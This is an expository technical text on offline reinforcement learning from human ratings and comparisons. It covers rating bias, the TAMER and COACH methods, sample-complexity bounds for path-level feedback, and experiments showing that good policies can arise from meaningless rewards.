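| Path | True rewards | True total | Average ratings | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
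| Steady | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Uneven | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 and 0 | 0.81 |

A learner that adds up the ratings chooses the uneven path, and more ratings only make it more certain.

Even a constant bias can do harm when paths differ in length. Suppose one path solves the customer's problem in 2 steps with a total reward of 1.0, and another takes 10 steps with a total of 0.5. If people rate every step 0.1 too high, the totals become 1.2 and 1.5, and the learner chooses the longer path. If the bias at each step is at most $B$, the total over $H$ steps can be off by $HB$, and the loss can reach $2HB$. For 20 steps and $B=0.05$, that is 2 points, compared with 0.1 for a single step.

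Rating the whole path once avoids the mistake in the table, because $1.0^2$ is still more than $0.9^2$. But it can still rank policies wrongly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe policy always achieves a total of 0.6, while a gamble achieves 1 or 0 with equal probability. The safe policy has the higher average total, 0.6 against 0.5. If people rate each path as the square of its total, however, the safe policy's average rating is 0.36 and the gamble's is 0.50. Only a straight-line relationship between totals and average ratings keeps the right order for every gamble.

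Taking the square root of each rating would fix this if the ratings had no noise. (With a single prompt, the same correction couldn't change which reply came first.) But suppose people rate the safe policy's paths 0 or 0.72 with equal probability, which still averages 0.36. The square roots are 0 and 0.85, which average 0.42 instead of 0.6. The operator would have to average many ratings of the same path before taking the root, and few logs have more than one rating per path.

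### Feedback on a step may already include the future

When people train robots or simulated animals with live feedback, that feedback may not be a reward. Suppose a trainer gives a virtual dog 1 point for each step towards a door and takes away half a point for each step back. A dog four steps from the door earns 4 points by walking straight there. Pacing back and forth earns half a point per round trip for as long as the session lasts, so it can eventually earn more. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, report that earlier studies often found such cycles when learners treated human feedback as reward.

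In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone avoided the cycles with a method called TAMER. It fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action in each context, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It never adds up feedback over future steps, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already taken the future into account.

If a trainer foresees later rewards and rates each step by the total reward from that point on, adding up the ratings counts later rewards more than once. Suppose one path has rewards of 1 and then 0, and another has 0 and then 0.8. The trainer rates the steps of the first path 1 and 0, and those of the second 0.8 and 0.8. The ratings sum to 1 and 1.6, so a learner that maximises the sum picks the second path, even though its total reward is lower. TAMER compares only the first ratings, 1 and 0.8, and picks the better path.

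TAMER assumes that the same action in the same context always deserves the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people instead judge an action against what the learner usually does. They model feedback as the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average total from here on if the learner takes action $a$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average total if it follows $\pi$ from the start. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 2, 5 and 8. A learner that nearly always takes the worst action deserves a score of about 3 for taking the middle one. Once it has learned to take the best action, the middle one deserves about −3.

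To test this, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. They had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds it took the shortest allowed route ("good"), a longer allowed route ("alright") or a route straight through the green cells ("bad"). In the third round every dog took the "alright" route. The table shows the scores for the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

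| Earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

People tended to reward the same action if the dog had been bad before and punish it otherwise, so their feedback depended on the dog's history. The exact numbers fit the advantage model less well. Repeating usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet people punished the dog that had always been "alright" at least as hard as the one that had got worse. The workers were also playing trainers, with treats and electric shocks marked on the rating scale. A customer who rates one conversation may not know how the chatbot usually behaves.

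MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, adjusts the policy directly with each piece of feedback $f$:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this converges to a policy that no small change can improve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses the same rule with feedback of −1, 0 or 1, which gives the direction of the change but little about its size.

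One of the COACH researchers trained a small wheeled robot with COACH and with TAMER. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one case with TAMER, the trainer had taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off, because the smaller amount of reward lowered TAMER's estimate of what staying still was worth. The test probably favoured COACH, since the trainer knew both methods and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved.

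COACH can also learn suboptimal behaviour, whether people give rewards, advantages or judgements of whether an action is the right one. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found this in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, and proved that a modified version, which works episode by episode, converges for all three.

The main danger in using a stored log is mixing feedback on different versions of a system. In the earlier example, the three actions were worth 2, 5 and 8. If people rated the middle action mostly while an early version was usually choosing the worst one, its average rating is close to 3. If they rated the best action mostly after a later version had started choosing it routinely, its average rating is close to 0. A learner that pools these ratings chooses the middle action. Comparing ratings only within each version would restore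 the right order.

If all the feedback consists of advantages relative to one fixed policy $\pi$, summing it is correct. For any new policy $\pi'$, the average sum of these advantages along its paths equals its value minus that of $\pi$. With exact advantages, the pacing dog can't raise its total by stepping away and back, because it loses at least as many points stepping away as it gains stepping back. Summing feedback is therefore a problem when people include the whole future in every score, punish too lightly, or judge against a changing standard.

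### Learning from one rating per path

People often give a single rating at the end of a task, for instance after a support call. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies this case and assumes that the rating is unbiased. Each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the path's rating $Y$ lies between 0 and $H$ and on average equals the sum of these rewards. The squared ratings from the gambling example would violate this assumption.

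Their algorithm starts with a policy that chooses at random and repeats two steps:

1. Choose a step-reward function $r$ and a value function $f$ together, by minimising
$$\sum_h\bigl[f(s_h,\pi)-f(s_h,a_h)\bigr]+\beta\,E(f,r)+\beta\Bigl(Y-\sum_h r(s_h,a_h)\Bigr)^2,$$
averaged over the log.
2. Multiply the policy's probability for each action by $e^{f/\eta}$ and rescale, so that actions with higher estimated values become more likely.

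The first term in the formula compares the current policy $\pi$ with the logged actions. Minimising it makes the policy look as bad as the data allow, which makes the method pessimistic. $E(f,r)$ measures how far the value function is from being consistent, where the value of each step equals its reward plus the expected value of what follows. The last term makes the hidden rewards add up to the path's rating. $\beta$ and $\eta$ set the weight of the data and the size of each policy update. At the end, the system picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random for each new task.

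Apart from logarithms and constants, the suboptimality is at most

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of paths and $C$ is the concentrability coefficient, now the largest ratio at any step. The candidate functions must include the true step rewards and be rich enough to represent the values the algorithm needs. An error of $\varepsilon$ then takes about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ paths. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this by 16, or by 4 if the acceptable error grows in proportion to the maximum total.

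### Why a single rating costs so much

Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can do better in general, since some tasks with $C\le2$ require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ paths. Their hard task is a chain with one context and two actions at each step, in which only the rewards are uncertain.

If the old system took each of two actions half the time at every step, the learner can decide which is better at a given step by comparing the average ratings of the $n/2$ paths that used each action. If a rating has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between these averages has a standard error of about $2\sigma/\sqrt n$. When the true gap is about that size, the learner will often pick the worse action, and over $H$ steps these losses add up to the order of $H\sigma/\sqrt n$.

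| What people rate | Standard deviation of a rating | Error at one step | Loss over $H$ steps | Paths for a loss of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | $1/2$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | $H/\sqrt n$ | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The whole path | $H/2$ | $H/\sqrt n$ | $H^2/\sqrt n$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

For 10 steps and a loss of 1 point out of 10, that means about 100 paths with every step rated, a total of 1,000 ratings, compared with 10,000 paths with one rating each.

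Ren and Xie put the increase in paths needed without a reward for every step at a factor of $H$, because earlier work had shown that some tasks need on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ paths even with those rewards. In those tasks the learner also has to find out how its actions change the context. It doesn't have to do this on the chain, so the difference there is a factor of $H^2$.

The calculation also shows that path ratings need more paths than step ratings only if their noise grows with the length of the task. Such growth is plausible for star ratings. If five stars cover totals from 0 to $H$, one star is worth $H/4$, so people who are typically off by one star misjudge the total by more in longer tasks. If people could judge a whole path as precisely as a single step, path ratings would need no more paths than step ratings and only $1/H$ as many ratings.

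Comparisons between two paths give nearly the same guarantee. The only change to the algorithm is that it uses the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between the two totals instead of the squared error. The term $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$ remains, but its constant factor depends on how informative the comparisons are over the full range of totals. That range grows with the length of the task, and one-sided comparisons give little information about the size of the difference, so the constant could become very large over long tasks.

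### When every step has to succeed

All of this assumes that the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. Some tasks earn a reward only if every step succeeds, as in a proof where one wrong line ruins the result. Ren and Xie prove that learning such a task with $H$ steps can require on the order of $2^H$ paths.

Think of a lock with 20 switches, each of which must be up or down. The old system set them at random, and the log records only whether the lock opened. Coverage looks excellent, because the right position of every switch appears in half of the paths, so $C=2$. But only about one path in a million opens the lock, and every failure rules out just one combination. According to their theorem, the expected suboptimality on a scale from 0 to 1 is at least

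$$\frac14\bigl(1-n\,2^{1-H}\bigr)$$

for the worst combination. With 1,000 paths this is still almost 0.25. With a rating for each switch, a single path would reveal the whole combination, since a switch in the wrong position must belong in the other one.

The result depends on the old system being poor at the task. If it had set each switch correctly 95% of the time, it would have opened the lock in 36% of paths, and the log would contain plenty of successes to copy. Ren and Xie also identify learnable tasks between the two extremes. Among other requirements, different step rewards must lead to noticeably different path ratings in these tasks. They measure this with a coefficient that compares the squared difference between two sets of step rewards with the resulting squared difference in path ratings. It is about 10 million for the 20 switches.

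### Good behaviour from meaningless rewards

Offline training can produce a good policy even when the rewards are wrong, so an operator who trains on ratings and gets a good policy may be mistaken to credit the ratings. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took standard datasets from simulated robots and replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 policies across five offline algorithms. On many datasets the policies were still good, and some beat policies trained on the true rewards.

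Pessimism over many steps explains how a learner can find a good policy even when the rewards are wrong. Suppose a one-legged robot has to hop for 10 steps, and the log of each attempt stops if the robot falls. A pessimistic learner assigns a very low value, say −2 per step, to anything the log doesn't cover. If the rewards are reversed so that each good hop counts as −1, hopping to the end scores −10. Falling after three hops scores −3 for the hops and −14 for the seven unknown steps, or −17 in total, so the learned policy is still to keep hopping.

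In a single-step task, a heavily pessimistic learner just copies the most frequent action. Over many steps, it also avoids logged actions that lead to states the log doesn't cover. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid where the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. The log contained many failed attempts, which ended early if they touched the lava. A policy that copied the log failed, but the pessimistic learner reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards.

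This works only if the data are favourable. If the log also contained a robot that stood still for 10 steps, that robot would total 0 under the reversed rewards, and the learner would stand still. Li and colleagues therefore require that any policy that stays within the data and scores well on the wrong reward is also nearly optimal for the true one. This holds if an expert produced all the data, because the only way to stay within the data is to act like the expert. It can also hold for poor data if longer paths are better, for example when the recording stops at a fall.

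The experiments fit this account. Wrong rewards worked well for the hopping robot and a walking robot on several datasets in which long episodes had high scores. They worked less well on datasets that mixed many kinds of behaviour, which offer more ways to survive without doing the task. For a running robot whose episodes all last 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards were usually no better than the system that produced the data. Among the algorithms, two with proven pessimism did best, while CQL, another popular one, almost always failed on the walking robot's data with wrong rewards.

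This complicates the usual advice to collect varied data. Wider coverage lets an algorithm learn a better policy from good ratings, but it also makes the result more sensitive to bad ones. If the data favour the wrong behaviour, pessimism may also preserve that behaviour even when the rewards are right.

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. If the best possible score is 100 and the worst of the three wrong rewards gives 75, the true rewards can account for at most 25 points. They divide the best score by this shortfall, here $100/25=4$, and a higher ratio indicates more favourable data. An operator with human ratings could run the same check by shuffling the ratings, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with the eBay titles.

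### A harder test

In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on less favourable data. For tasks with a simulated robot arm, Li and colleagues had used paths from a competent script, most with added noise. In Yang and colleagues' datasets, only 50 of 1,000 paths came from a noisy script, and the rest came from a policy that took random actions 80% of the time. Their method, OPRIDE, learns a reward model from ten comparisons of path segments, judged by the simulator's reward instead of by a person. On the scale below, 100 is roughly expert level.

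| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Push around a wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |

The learned rewards did best on every task, and by a wide margin on coffee push and sweep. On the push task, though, a reward of zero did almost as well. Copying the data scored only 1.2 there, so nearly all of the 57.5 points came from how the algorithm handled the data rather than from any reward. In a separate run with ten comparisons, OPRIDE scored 50.9 on the push task, less than the zero reward. A developer who tested only on that task could easily have overestimated how informative the comparisons were.

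### Turning comparisons of paths into rewards

An operator who has comparisons of paths can also skip the reward model. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives every step of the preferred path a reward of 1 and every step of the other path a reward of −1. Any offline algorithm that accepts ordinary rewards can then train on the labeled data.

They prove that these labels fit the recorded choices best if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no combination of context and action appears twice. The fit improves as the preferred path's total rises and the other's falls, and with no repeated steps, every label can go to its limit. But the best-fitting labels can still be inaccurate. For two paths of 20 steps, they imply totals of 20 and −20, even if the person found the paths almost equally good. A bad step in the preferred path also gets a reward of 1, and this error averages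 out only if the algorithm generalises across similar steps in many paths.

Xu and colleagues tested the labels on nine datasets from the same three simulated robots, using choices that a computer generated from the true rewards. They compared the labels with a fitted reward model and with IPL, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Training signal | Average score over nine datasets |
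|---|---|
| True rewards | 85.0 |
| Binary labels | 65.2 |
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | 56.2 |
| IPL | 39.0 |

Binary labels beat both alternatives on seven datasets and came last on the other two, the medium-quality data for the hopping and walking robots. The comparison includes no run with zero or shuffled labels, so we can't tell how much of the 65.2 points came from the preferences. The hopping and walking robots are the ones for which Li and colleagues often got good results from meaningless rewards. The running robot's data are a better test because its episodes all have the same length. Binary labels beat the reward model on all three of that robot's datasets.

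When a path appears in several comparisons, its labels average out, so a path that wins three of four gets an average label of 0.5 per step. This average depends on the paths it was compared with, so a mediocre path compared with terrible ones can get a higher label than a good path compared with excellent ones. Random pairing removes this problem, but the average label is then an increasing function of the path's total, not the total itself. If people nearly always pick the better path, even when it is only slightly better, the labels reflect the path's rank and not how much better it is. A risky policy can then look better than a safe one with a higher average total, as it did when people rated each path by the square of its total.
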